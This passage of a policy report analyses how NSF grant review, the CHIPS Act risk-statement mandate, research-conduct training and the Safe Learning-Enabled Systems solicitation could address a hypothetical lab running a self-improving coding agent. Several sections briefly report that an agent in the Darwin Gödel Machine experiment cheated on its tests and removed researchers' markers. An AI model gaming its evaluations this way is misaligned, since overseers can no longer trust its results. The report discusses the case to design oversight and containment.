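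Under the guidance, a researcher who had planned a coding camp for girls had to open it to all children. She could still design activities around geography, income or type of college, as long as these were not an indirect way of choosing participants by race or sex. NSF also applied the guidance to existing awards and terminated those that did not fit its priorities. It returned proposals on the same grounds, some after reviewers had written their assessments. Panchanathan resigned that month, but the guidance was still on NSF's website in July.

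NSF thus changed in a single day which benefits counted most, while the wording in the PAPPG and the law stayed the same. A future director could do the same for safety by announcing, for instance, that NSF would give priority to autonomous-agent projects that protect the public's welfare and return proposals with no containment plan. Researchers would probably respond quickly, as they did in 2025, because their funding would depend on it.

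Such a statement would have a weaker legal basis, though. In 2025 NSF ranked goals that Congress had already listed, and preventing harm is not one of them, so NSF would have to present containment as a contribution to health and welfare or to national defense. The next director could also withdraw the statement as easily as this one issued it. Many researchers saw the 2025 changes as political interference in merit review, and they might distrust a safety priority introduced the same way.

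### Fewer reviews since December 2025

In a staff memorandum of 1 December 2025, NSF then cut the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two (NSF, 2025). One of the two may come from an NSF employee if the agency cannot get enough outside reviews, which it expected to be rare. The new minimum took effect on 8 December through the supplement to the PAPPG. NSF had just lost 43 days to a government shutdown and had fewer people to deal with the backlog. By February 2026 its staff was at 65 percent of the level of a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*).

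Panels now have less influence too. NSF told program officers to keep most panel summaries between three and five sentences long. Program officers may recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it, and panelists may no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer has set aside.

NSF kept both criteria, and a program officer can still ask for more than two reviews. But with fewer reviewers, it is less likely that someone will raise an unusual concern. Suppose one in ten experts on coding agents would think to ask how the lab contains its system. The chance that at least one reviewer asks is about 27 percent with three independent reviewers and 19 percent with two. Because the criteria do not prompt reviewers to ask about harm, NSF relies more on one of them happening to think of it than it would if the question were on the form.

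The Board's own proposals have moved much more slowly. In a December 2025 report that followed a three-year study, it recommended keeping the two criteria but renaming broader impacts "Societal Benefits". That would make the criterion easier to understand, but it would also weaken the case for weighing harm, because the word "impacts" covers harms as well as benefits. The Board also proposed clearer guidance on the role of criteria that apply only to particular solicitations, and specific considerations for program staff. Either could include a question about risk, although the Board's summary does not mention one. The Board expected to work with NSF on these changes during 2026, but its members lost their posts in April.

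Solicitations are still the simplest place to add a question about harm, because NSF already allows extra review criteria in them. But NSF plans to publish fewer, broader solicitations, so a criterion written for self-improving agents would have to fit into one that also covers very different work.

### Two reviews of the same proposal

Suppose the hypothetical lab's proposal describes the coding agent, the overnight runs and the workshop for teachers but doesn't mention containment. Two reviewers who know the field could answer the five questions very differently.

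| Question | Enthusiastic reviewer | Worried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to benefit society | Faulty software costs businesses money and exposes private data. An agent that learns to repair it would help almost everyone who uses a computer. | The same skills would help an agent break into other systems. The proposal counts the benefits and leaves out the possible damage. |
| Originality | The agent improves its own code, so the results could change how people build software. | The method is new enough that nobody can say in advance which changes the agent will make to itself. |
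| Quality of the plan | The lab tests every version on the same problems and keeps the best one. | The lab keeps whatever scores highest and has no check for cheating. Nobody watches the agent at night or can stop it quickly. |
| Qualifications | The professor has built coding agents before. | Nobody on the team has worked in computer security. |
| Resources | The campus cluster is powerful enough, and the budget covers access to a commercial language model. | Other departments use the same cluster, and the lab has no isolated machine. |

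Both reviewers have applied the criteria properly. The worried reviewer's point about damage to society is the least persuasive, because it depends on guesses about what the agent might learn to do. A program officer could reasonably answer that nearly all security research has the same problem. The reviewer's objections to the plan and the resources are harder to dismiss, because anyone can confirm them by reading the proposal.

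The reviewer could strengthen the objection to the plan by presenting it as a scientific flaw under intellectual merit, the criterion that most NSF staff weigh more heavily than broader impacts. If the lab kept a version of the agent that had cheated on its tests, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the lab's published results would be wrong even if the agent never left the cluster.

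### What NSF could do with the worried review

NSF could fund the project anyway if the program officer decided that the enthusiastic reviewer had the better argument. If the only two reviews disagree, a careful program officer might ask a computer security specialist for a third. NSF encourages staff to use the minimum number of reviews, but it has not forbidden more.

NSF could also turn the proposal down. It rejects most proposals, so a single serious criticism can be enough, and the program officer would not need to show that the agent was dangerous. An applicant can ask NSF to reconsider a rejection, so the program officer has reason to base the decision on gaps in the plan instead of a general fear of AI. But the lab could still run the same experiment with other funding.

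It would be better for the professor to add precautions to the proposal before NSF funds it, because they would then become part of the award. The December 2025 memorandum has made this harder. NSF now officially discourages program officers from negotiating with applicants beyond what they need to reach a funding decision or ensure compliance with the rules, and it told its divisions to stop requiring applicants to respond to reviews. A program officer who wanted a containment plan would have to conclude that she could not recommend the project without one. The reviewer's concerns would make that reasonable, but getting the plan would take time that her managers want her to spend on the backlog.

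A program officer could also ask the grants office to add a special condition to the award notice, or recommend a continuing grant so that NSF could review the lab's precautions before releasing the next installment. NSF prefers standard grants but allows exceptions, including where an official finds "significant risk". The memorandum does not define the phrase, which was probably written with budgets in mind, but a program officer could plausibly apply it to an agent that rewrites itself on a shared cluster.

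NSF could also return the proposal without completing the review. Since December 2025 it has been able to do this when a proposal lacks enough content for effective merit review, which according to the memorandum means that the description is too thin for a reviewer to assess its "potential merit or impact". NSF could argue that nobody can assess the impact of a self-improving agent without knowing what it can access. That would stretch a rule meant for incomplete proposals, and the lab could reply that NSF never asked about containment in the PAPPG.

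NSF's Chief Science Officer could also hold back a project that worried a reviewer, because the officer has to sign off on award recommendations as part of the agency's response to the August 2025 executive order on grants. Research societies are wary of this power because an official can also use it to block a project for political reasons. Neely reported in September 2026 that FASEB had asked NSF to keep peer review as the main basis for awards and to limit review by senior leaders.

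Whatever NSF decides, it will send the professor a copy of the review that raised the concern, without the reviewer's name. If the project goes ahead unchanged, the professor can still put the agent on an isolated machine before the first overnight run.

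## The law that tells NSF to weigh societal risk in proposals

Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave NSF until 9 August 2024 to change its proposal instructions so that applicants would have to address the ethical and societal side of their research. At the end of November 2026, NSF had still not put such an instruction into force, so a lab that left containment out of its proposal could truthfully say that NSF never asked about it.

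### The duties and the options

Section 10343, now section 19052 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, fills less than a page. It includes things the NSF director "shall" do and things applicants "may" do, so a reader has to distinguish between them to judge how strict the section is.

| Words in the law | Who has to act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "shall revise proposal instructions" | Director | NSF must change its rulebook by the deadline |
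| "where such considerations are applicable" | Director, then applicants | Projects that raise no such considerations are exempt, but Congress did not list them |
| "shall be evaluated by the Director" | Director | NSF must assess what an applicant writes |
| "shall factor into award decisions, as deemed necessary by the Director" | Director | NSF decides how much weight to give it, if any |
| "proposers may include, as appropriate" | Nobody | Applicants choose what to cover |
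| "shall encourage recipients to update" | Director | NSF must invite news of risks in annual reports, and universities may ignore the invitation |

The first duty would affect applicants as soon as NSF carried it out, because the new instructions must "require" them to include ethical and societal considerations. NSF already returns proposals that lack a required section, and under its *Proposal Preparation Instructions* only a solicitation with different rules or a senior official's advance approval can excuse an applicant. If a professor ignored the subject, NSF could therefore return the proposal before any expert read it.

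Applicants would have much more freedom over the content. They may describe "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", including ways the research could lead, by accident or by design, to technology that causes significant harm, or they may state that no such implications are apparent. They may also explain how to reduce the risks and how partnerships could help. Because all of this is optional, the hypothetical lab might meet the legal minimum with a paragraph about its partnership with a local software company, unless NSF asked for more in its instructions.

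The lab would have some trouble claiming it could foresee no risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment had already produced an agent that cheated on a test, and a professor working on such agents would almost certainly know about it. But the professor could argue that a program taking programming tests poses no risk to *society*, even if it might harm the campus cluster. Congress expected NSF to settle such arguments by consulting outsiders and writing "clear guidance" on what counts as a readily foreseeable or quantifiable risk. It also wanted the policy to match the rules on human subjects as far as practicable. That would be difficult because those rules tell review boards to set aside the long-range effects of new knowledge, while Section 10343 asks applicants to consider them.

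NSF has to evaluate the applicant's statement, taking account of any relevant input from peer reviewers. It would break the law if it never read the statements, but probably not if it read them and gave them no weight, because the director decides when they need to affect an award. Congress attached no penalty to any part of the section.

### Whether a mitigation plan would bind the lab

A mitigation plan in a funded proposal would bind the university, because the proposal is part of the award. But the lab could usually change the plan by notifying NSF, as it can with any other promise about methods.

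How much NSF could enforce would depend on the lab's wording. The law invites applicants to describe how solutions "can mitigate" risks. The lab could do that by writing that isolated machines can reduce the danger, and then run the agent on the shared cluster without breaking a promise. It would break one if it had written that the agent will run only on an isolated machine. The law also mentions a plan to implement the measures "as appropriate", so NSF could reasonably use its instructions to ask for commitments instead of descriptions.

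Section 10343 also gives applicants a reason to say little. A professor who names a risk and offers a plan takes on a duty that a less careful one avoids by asserting that no risk is apparent. University research offices, which submit the proposals, would probably recommend vague language. NSF could counter this incentive by treating a bare denial as a flaw when the project involves software that rewrites itself, and its duty to evaluate the statements would give it grounds to do so.

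### Where the clause came from

Congress first took up the idea in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. In the act's ethics provision for NSF (15 U.S.C. § 9451), Congress gave its opinion that emerging research, "including artificial intelligence", might carry risks that are apparent at the basic research stage, and that considering them during design and review might prevent harm. The provision required nothing of applicants, but it told NSF's director to report on options for requiring "an ethics or risk statement" with some or all applications. The report was due six months after the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study that NSF had agreed to sponsor.

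In 2022 Congress reused most of the opinion, but replaced "risks" with "implications" and dropped the mention of AI, since the new section covers every field NSF funds. The larger change was that Congress ordered NSF to act, after previously asking for a report on options. The final law is also looser than an earlier House bill, H.R. 2225, which House Science Committee Democrats described as requiring an "ethics statement" in award proposals. The law refers instead to "ethical and societal considerations", which an applicant can address in different parts of the proposal without writing a separate statement.

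The sponsored study, the National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), came out the same year. Its committee recommended that everyone who funds computing research, including companies, require proposals to address ethical and societal issues. The committee considered bias and privacy as well as "extreme risks" from safety and security failures that could physically harm many people.

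The committee's recommendations were stricter than the law in some respects. It wanted funders to publish criteria for judging these parts of a proposal and to put people on review panels who could apply them. It also wanted researchers to report any unexpected consequences during and after the project, whereas Congress only told NSF to encourage updates. It recognized that young researchers might fear losing future funding if they reported problems, and asked funders to respond with guidance instead of blame.

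The committee advised against a separate ethics section because researchers would treat it as an add-on. That is sensible advice for getting researchers to think about ethics, but it makes the requirement harder to enforce. NSF staff can see at once that a section is missing, but they would have to read all 15 pages to find out whether a researcher had dealt with containment in the description of the experiments. The committee also admitted that there was "little if any empirical data" on whether its recommendations worked, and suggested that funders evaluate them after about five years.

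David Guston, who ran an NSF-funded center on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, traced the idea back much further in *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations” in the CHIPS and Science Act* (2023), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. When Congress was debating whether to create NSF, the biophysicist Detlev Bronk argued that social scientists should work alongside natural scientists to prevent some problems from arising. Other leading scientists wanted the social sciences left out, and NSF took about 20 years to include them formally. Later attempts to build social questions into research covered single fields. For example, NSF opened two centers on nanotechnology and society in 2005, and soon afterwards it made a societal component a condition of funding for a synthetic biology engineering center. Guston thought Section 10343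 was the first attempt to build social questions into everything NSF funds.

Guston probably overstated the law's force. He quoted it as providing that these considerations "shall factor into award decisions" but left out the words that follow, "as deemed necessary by the Director". In *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, a set of replies to his essay, Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who voted for the act, wrote that the provisions were meant to "empower" scientists to consider the implications of their work, in keeping with a tradition of scientific self-governance. One legislator's later account has little legal weight, but it fits the phrase he omitted better than his reading does.

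Guston's warning about the broader impacts criterion is more useful. He cited the philosopher Adam Briggle, who argued that the criterion presents every impact as positive, although innovation always produces losers. Briggle concluded that it threatens scientists with accountability without changing anything. A risk requirement that every applicant could satisfy with the same stock paragraph would have the same result.

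### What NSF did about the deadline

NSF had a good opportunity to comply on time when it issued the current PAPPG, which took effect on 20 May 2024, less than three months before the deadline. In its summary of that edition, NSF (2024) listed several parts of the CHIPS Act that it was carrying out, including a certification about foreign talent recruitment programs, annual reports on foreign money and development plans for graduate students, but it did not list Section 10343.

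NSF asked for advice instead, 18 days after the deadline. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 27 August. NSF repeated the request on 9 September in a letter signed by ten senior officials, with responses due by 15 November. It later extended that date to 13 December because some people had asked for more time.

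In seven questions, NSF asked which research people found worrying, how to weigh risks against benefits, and how it could add ethical and safety considerations to its proposal instructions and merit review. It said it would use the replies, "at its discretion", to help plan programs, initiatives and funding opportunities. NSF did not mention using them to change its proposal instructions, the one thing Congress had ordered it to change, although it reserved the right to use the ideas in its policies. NSF has since archived the letter.

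The replies came too late for the next rulebook, PAPPG 26-1, because NSF published its draft one day before the comment period ended. NSF later based the GFA on that draft. When NSF postponed the new edition, it could still have added the requirement through a supplement. NSF made 16 changes in Supplement 1, some of which carried out other sections of the CHIPS Act, such as those on research security training and a ban on funding universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes (Chinese-backed language and culture centers). Supplement 1 did not mention Section 10343, and the narrower Supplement 2 deals mainly with other matters.

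The GFA gives little reason to expect a change soon. In its June 2026 notice, NSF said one purpose of the draft was to make changes required by statute, but it did not name this one, and its July presentation did not mention it either. If the final GFA included the requirement, it would be more than two years late.

NSF has done better with another part of the section, which tells it to fund research on the societal effects of the work it supports and on ways to reduce the risks. It had two such programs when it asked for comments. According to NSF, one of them, Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, made second-phase awards of up to $1.5 million over three years to each of 14 teams working on AI, biotechnology or disasters. At the time, NSF did not require its other applicants to consider societal risk.

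Another provision of the same act, the U.S. Code's *Ethical, legal, and societal considerations*, directs NSF's director to involve experts on the social side of science and to invite public input "as appropriate". NSF could therefore comply without asking the hypothetical lab anything.

### What the commenters asked for

FASEB (2024) "strongly" discouraged NSF from using merit review to assess ethical or security risks, nearly the opposite of what another scholarly association advised. FASEB argued that reviewers are there to judge the science and that many of them would not know how to assess such risks. It preferred that NSF employees check only the proposals NSF already wanted to fund. It also suggested expanding research ethics training and having the National Science Board set up a standing expert group, modeled on the one that screens requests for genetic data from HeLa cells, a line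 grown from the tissue of a patient named Henrietta Lacks.

The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2024) wanted merit review to play a larger part, and asked NSF to emphasize in its solicitations that proposals must explicitly address ethical, societal and safety considerations, so that applicants would think about them from the start. It also wanted NSF to train reviewers to judge broader impacts consistently and to put people with suitable expertise on panels.

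FASEB's plan to ask only the likely winners for a statement seems compatible with the law. Congress assigned the evaluation to the director, who can delegate it to staff, and required the considerations to be part of a proposal "prior to making the award", so NSF could collect them late in the process. Since NSF funds fewer than one research proposal in five, the plan would save researchers more than four-fifths of the writing time.

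The drawback is that researchers would write the statement after designing the project. It would also reach NSF staff when they most want to finish the award, and there are fewer of them than in 2024. FASEB's expert group would be hard to set up now because the Board lost all its members in April 2026. AERA's plan would warn researchers earlier, but reviewers would have to do more work at a time when NSF is asking for fewer reviews and shorter panel summaries.

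### Whether anyone could make NSF act

Section 10343 does not give anyone a specific right to sue. The general remedy is the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It lets a court order an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to a discrete action that the law requires. The duty to revise the proposal instructions fits that description well because it is a single task with a deadline, but the duty to let ethical considerations affect awards does not, because the director decides when that is necessary.

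Finding someone entitled to sue would be harder. A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury, and the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that a general interest in seeing the government obey the law is not enough. An ethics organization that disapproved of the delay would probably fail. A researcher in another department whose data sat on the same cluster as the self-improving agent would have a better claim, but she would need to show that the agent posed a real threat to her data and that the missing instruction contributed to it.

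Even a successful suit would achieve little. The court could order NSF to revise the instructions by a certain date but could not dictate their content, and NSF might comply by adding a few sentences that repeated the law. Suits against the federal government generally must be filed within six years, so a plaintiff would have until August 2030 if a court counted from the missed deadline.

Congress has quicker options. A committee could ask NSF's leaders about the delay at a hearing, or the appropriations committees could use the reports that accompany NSF's budget to direct it to finish the job. NSF usually takes such directions seriously because the same committees decide its funding the following year. The fiscal 2027 budget is still unsettled, so the committees could include this direction now.

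### Two trials of written risk statements

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for AI research, ran a large trial of written statements by requiring every paper to include one on its broader impact, covering harms as well as benefits. The terms resembled the most lenient reading of Section 10343 because authors could state that they foresaw no societal consequences, and the organizers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

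*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a sample of the NeurIPS statements. They covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to reduce harm. But they varied in how specific and certain they were, and in whether they dealt with good or bad effects. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), which collected the statements from all the papers at the conference, concludes that such a requirement needs suitable incentives, clear guidance and open discussion. NeurIPS had already replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

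The trial is good evidence that AI researchers can discuss possible harms when asked, and that the quality will be uneven if nobody explains what to write. NSF should therefore take the duty to publish guidance as seriously as the duty to change the instructions. The trial could not show whether writing a statement makes research safer, because the authors had already finished the work. NSF would get its statements before the experiments began, but from people competing for money, who have more reason to play down a risk than authors who knew that their statement alone could not get their paper rejected.

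Stanford University tried a much stricter review requirement. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds research by Stanford's own faculty, agreed to withhold grants until researchers completed an Ethics and Society Review. Applicants described the risks their projects posed to society and how they would reduce them. After the institute had chosen proposals on merit, a panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statements, gave advice and could ask for changes. The review resembles the late check that FASEB proposed, but Stanford used professors instead of administrative staff. The National Academies committee recommended it as a model for other funders to learn from.

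Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the review, described its first year in *ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It cleared most of the small grants without further questions and discussed the rest with the researchers. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. They also wanted more help thinking through the issues.

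These results are encouraging, but the researchers were reporting on their own behavior to colleagues who had a say in their funding, and there was no comparison group. Nobody measured whether the changed projects did less harm. The panel's most common concerns also differed from the hazard in the hypothetical lab, where the agent might damage other people's computers during the experiment itself. A panel without a computer security specialist could easily miss that hazard.

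Scale is the main obstacle to copying Stanford's method. NSF makes about 140 times as many research awards each year as the number of proposals Stanford's panel handled in its first year, and it now discourages the back-and-forth with applicants that made the review work. But Congress required ethical considerations only "where such considerations are applicable". Under that wording, NSF could reserve full review for a few kinds of project, including agents that modify themselves, and let the rest submit a short statement. A small panel could probably manage that workload.

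## Research-conduct training: what must be taught and whether it changes behavior

NSF has yet to carry out the 2022 instruction on societal risk, but another ethics mandate has applied to universities since January 2010. Any university that wants NSF research money must train the people it pays with that money in the responsible conduct of research (RCR), the professional rules on matters such as honest data, authorship and peer review. Most NSF rules address the university or the professor, but this one also covers doctoral students, including those who run AI agents.

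### From the statute to the classroom

In Section 7009 of the America COMPETES Act of 2007, Congress directed NSF to require each applicant institution to describe in its proposal a plan for "appropriate training and oversight" of the undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on the project. The CHIPS and Science Act expanded this requirement in 2022. According to the U.S. Code's *Responsible conduct of research* (2022), the plan must now also cover faculty and other senior personnel, and the training must include mentoring, research security threats, and federal rules on export control, disclosure and reporting.

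NSF applies the statute more loosely than its wording suggests. The official who submits a proposal certifies that the university has a training plan, but the proposal does not describe it. NSF may ask to see the plan, according to the University of Maryland's copy of the *Award and Administration Guide*, which contains older NSF rules, but reviewers never see it. The statute also covers everyone "participating in the proposed research project", while NSF covers only those it supports to conduct research. In the hypothetical lab, the doctoral student paid from the grant has to take the training, but a postdoc who works on the same agent with a private foundation's money does not, unless the university's own policy is broader.

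NSF extended the training certification to cover faculty and senior personnel for proposals due on or after 31 July 2023. Since 2 December 2025, NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) has required the official to certify that the training addresses all the subjects Congress named in 2022. Each certification applies only to the project in that proposal, and NSF exempts awards made before the change.

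The university must designate someone to oversee compliance and must verify that the people NSF supports complete the training. NSF leaves most other decisions to the university. It specifies some of the content but accepts seminars, web courses, workshops or mentoring, according to the University of Houston's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Requirements for Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR)*. It sets no minimum length, and COGR, an association of research institutions, notes that NSF has historically let universities decide how often people repeat the training. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, pays more attention to quality. Since January 2025, NIH has counted the adequacy of the training plan toward the score of applications for one of its main training grants, according to Syracuse University (2025).

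Campus rules vary accordingly. Ohio State gives people 60 days from joining an NSF project to finish an online course, expects professors to discuss responsible practice with their students, and warns that NSF may audit the training records. UT Austin's *Institutional Plan for Responsible and Ethical Conduct of Research Training* treats an award as out of compliance if someone has not met the requirements after a year, and the university may then delay progress reports or additional funds. An AI agent that runs every night could complete 60 runs before a student's training was due at Ohio State, and about 365 at UT Austin.

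### What the Inspector General found

The only broad official check of this system is the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Review of Institutions' Implementation of NSF's Responsible Conduct of Research Requirements* (2017). The office, which audits NSF independently of the agency's managers, contacted 53 institutions in 24 states that had applied for NSF funding in 2013. It requested training plans and tried to interview a senior administrator, the training administrator and some trainees at each.

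The investigators dropped five community colleges that received only education grants, which NSF's policy does not cover. Of the other 48 institutions, 11 (23 percent) had no training plan when the investigators first wrote to them. Nine of the 11 were small colleges. Eight of the 11 wrote a plan after receiving the letter, but eight of the 45 institutions that then had plans could not tell whether their students were getting the required training.

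These figures show that a signed certification could be false for years without NSF noticing. They don't give a national rate, because the investigators drew 200 institutions at random and then picked 53 by judgment to get a mix of sizes and locations. The investigators also looked at what the training consisted of.

| Practice | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Trainees could meet the requirement online or by reading documents | 34 of 47 |
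| Only people supported by NSF had to take the training | 34 of 47 |
| NSF-funded people could start research before training | 22 of 44 |
| Faculty had to take training in at least some cases | 7 of 46 |
| The institution assessed risk to decide who needed which training, as NSF advised | None |

One institution required trainees only to read an introductory federal text on research conduct. Others counted generic lab safety or computer security courses as training. The investigators thought such approaches did little to educate anyone, but they had no basis for calling them insufficient because NSF had never defined "appropriate training". In its 2007 report on the act, the House had asked NSF to promptly provide universities with guidelines or templates, but ten years later NSF had not done so.

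Trainees who had only taken online courses described them as common sense, repetitive or irrelevant to their research, and many wished they could have discussed cases. About 65 percent of those who expressed a preference favored interactive training. Yet at a university that offered both, only 5 percent chose the in-person course. Busy students evidently pick the quicker option, so a university that wants them to practice difficult decisions has to require it.

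The office also found that training had missed faculty and project leaders, who accounted for 67 of NSF's 70 findings of plagiarism between fiscal 2012 and 2016. Several of them claimed not to know that copied words need quotation marks. Congress closed this gap in the law in 2022, though not necessarily in practice, when it extended the training requirement to faculty.

No comparable public review of the training seems to have followed. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2025) commissioned a review of 100 recipients, but it dealt with NSF's harassment terms. Outside researchers have looked at universities' plans. A survey of 91 institutions, cited in the 2017 review, found that nearly four in five accepted online training alone. Lab Manager's *Study Finds Most Universities Lack Best Practices in NSF-Mandated Research Integrity Plans* quotes a West Virginia University researcher who said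 that treating integrity as a compliance exercise could be "more harmful to the goal than doing nothing at all". That strong claim has some basis, but the evidence of harm is thin.

### Whether the training works

Most studies measure what trainees know or how they reason about a written case, because researchers can test both at the end of a course. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes et al., 2009) pooled 26 evaluations and found a modest overall benefit. Separate seminars did better than lessons embedded in existing courses, and interactive, case-based courses did better than others.

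A later meta-analysis, *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts and colleagues, 2017), was more favorable. It combined 66 studies covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants and found sizable benefits, which seemed to have grown over the previous decade. But many of these studies evaluated courses that researchers had carefully designed and chosen to study, and a click-through module that a university buys to meet NSF's rule may do much less. Antes and colleagues (2010) tested trainees in existing RCR courses in *Evaluating the Effects That Existing Instruction on Responsible Conduct of Research Has on Ethical Decision Making* and found no overall improvement and some signs of harm.

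The best type of teaching also depends on the goal. Katsarov and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, analyzed 75 effects from 30 studies by type of outcome. Knowledge improved most when people studied individually and then discussed and applied the standards. For the other outcomes, exercises that involved learners emotionally in solving a problem worked best, and discussing ethical problems in a mainly intellectual way was significantly less effective.

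Evidence on how scientists behave after training is much scarcer. Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *What Do Mentoring and Training in the Responsible Conduct of Research Have to Do with Scientists' Misbehavior?*, used a survey of NIH-funded researchers with replies from 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists. Early-career scientists who had received ethics training were more likely to report problematic handling of data. Mid-career scientists who had been trained both in separate courses and as part of other teaching reported fewer problems in three areas, including cutting corners. The survey cannot show that training caused either result. Trained people may be better at recognizing their own lapses, and about half of those surveyed didn't reply.

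Mentoring had a clearer association with behavior in the same survey, but the direction depended on the kind of mentoring. Early-career researchers whose mentors talked to them about ethics reported fewer problems, while those whose mentors coached them on professional survival reported more. For the hypothetical lab, this suggests that the professor's reaction when the student reports a slow overnight run may matter more than the course.

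Plagiarism is a partial exception to the lack of evidence about conduct. *Interventions to Prevent Misconduct and Promote Integrity in Research and Publication* (Marusic et al., 2016) reviewed 31 studies with 9,571 participants. It rated the evidence as very weak overall, but found that practical training, especially with software that detects copied text, might reduce plagiarism. The Inspector General's office suggested that this is because the rules on quotation and citation are close to a formula, and software can check whether someone followed them.

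### What the new rulebook would add

Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*, reported that Guide 13 of the June draft GFA would expand the training to cover research security, export controls, disclosure, federal reporting requirements and the reporting of misconduct. She described this as adding national security literacy to a mandate that had focused on ethics. Universities have had to certify training in most of these subjects since December 2025, so the main change for them would be the instruction on reporting misconduct.

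Universities have objected mainly to duplicate training. Senior researchers must already take research security training in the year before a proposal, and the June draft put overlapping subjects in both that training and research-conduct training. In *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026), the UC Office of the President asked NSF to accept one course for both.

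The December 2025 certification does not list AI agents among its subjects, and neither do these accounts of the draft. The nearest provision is the mention of AI-based tools in NSF's misconduct definition, which the June draft left out again, according to Rock-Torcivia. Even with that mention, nobody would have to teach the student how to contain a program that rewrites itself.

### A module for people who run self-improving agents

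NSF could probably add such a subject without a new law. The statute lists its three subjects after the word "including", so the list need not be complete, and what counts as "appropriate" training can reasonably depend on the research. The idea has some support among scientists. FASEB (2024) suggested expanded ethics training that would cover safety and security. Key personnel on research grants might have to complete this training and later renew it.

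The content follows from what could go wrong in the hypothetical lab. Before anyone started an overnight run, they would need to be able to:

1. list everything the agent can reach, including other departments' files, stored passwords and the open internet, and cut off whatever it doesn't need;
2. set limits on time and spending, name the person who can stop the run, and test that the stop works;
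3. keep logs and test answers where the agent cannot change them, and save every version so that the lab can go back to an earlier one;
4. read the changes behind a sudden rise in the score, because the agent may have found a way to cheat;
5. recognize an incident, preserve the evidence, and know whether to call the cluster's managers, the university, NSF or an outside organization;
6. tell the university and NSF before weakening a precaution that the proposal describes.

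The fourth lesson could use the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Trainees could receive the agent's code from before and after it cheated and work out what happened. For the second and fifth lessons, an instructor could run a harmless program that tries to leave its isolated machine, and students could practice stopping it and writing the report. Exercises like these fit the evidence better than slides about responsibility. Most of the lessons also produce something another person can check, such as a list, a log or a tested stop command, much as text-matching software lets someone check for plagiarism.

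The module would not take much time. If it lasted two hours, a lab of five people would spend ten hours on it in total, a twelfth of the time NSF estimates for preparing one proposal. NSF also has a model for sharing the cost of development. It and three other agencies provided four online modules on research security, and the SECURE Center, which supports universities in that field, later condensed them into one that all four agencies accept. A shared module would still need local instructors for the exercises, and few ethics offices employ anyone who could run them.

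The best argument for training is that it can reach students before anything has gone wrong, whereas NSF's reporting rules mostly apply afterwards. It would also help students who have never managed a network and may not realize that a program running under their account can open any file they can. But training comes early only if the university requires it, and at half of the institutions with data in the 2017 review, people could start work before being trained. A university could solve this by opening cluster accounts for self-modifying agents only after both the student and the professor have passed the training module. The professor should be included because professors set the deadlines and decide whether a slow, isolated run is acceptable.

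Ignorance is only part of the problem, though. A trained student may know why she should not open the connection and still do it when the proxy slows the runs and a paper is due. She would not have breached the training requirement, which ends when she completes the course. A professor who attended every session and then decided that the agent needed full internet access would not have breached it either. The certification covers whether a plan exists and what subjects it addresses, but does not limit what the lab may do with an agent.

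A training module might also make stricter rules less likely. NSF could cite it as its response to the danger, and after an accident a university could present completion certificates as evidence of care. But a containment rule would work poorly in a lab where nobody knew how to test containment, so NSF would need the training anyway if it ever imposed such a rule. The module would be most useful if the award also included a specific promise and the people who had to keep it practiced doing so before the first run.

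## Funding calls that ask for safety: the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

NSF can also influence safety by publishing a call for the research it wants. In February 2023 it issued a solicitation called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which offered funding for work on making AI systems safe and ruled out any proposal without a safety plan. The program ran for two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024.

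### What NSF wanted to fund

A learning-enabled system has a machine learning component, such as a car whose software has learned to recognize pedestrians. NSF wanted researchers to show, by experiment or mathematical proof, that such systems would stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Besides crashes and wrong predictions, its examples of unsafe behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives". That phrase fairly describes what an agent later did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment when it removed the researchers' markers.

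NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024, on about nine projects a year. A "Foundation" project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and a "Synergy" project up to $1.5 million over four. The hypothetical lab's $600,000 request would have fit the Foundation category.

Every proposal needed four labeled sections in addition to the usual ones. The last column of the table shows what the lab might have written if it had turned its coding agent into a safety project.

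| Section | What NSF wanted | What the lab might have written |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it | A language model proposes changes to the agent's code |
| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, and why it is critical | The agent must never alter a file outside its own folder, because other departments use the same cluster |
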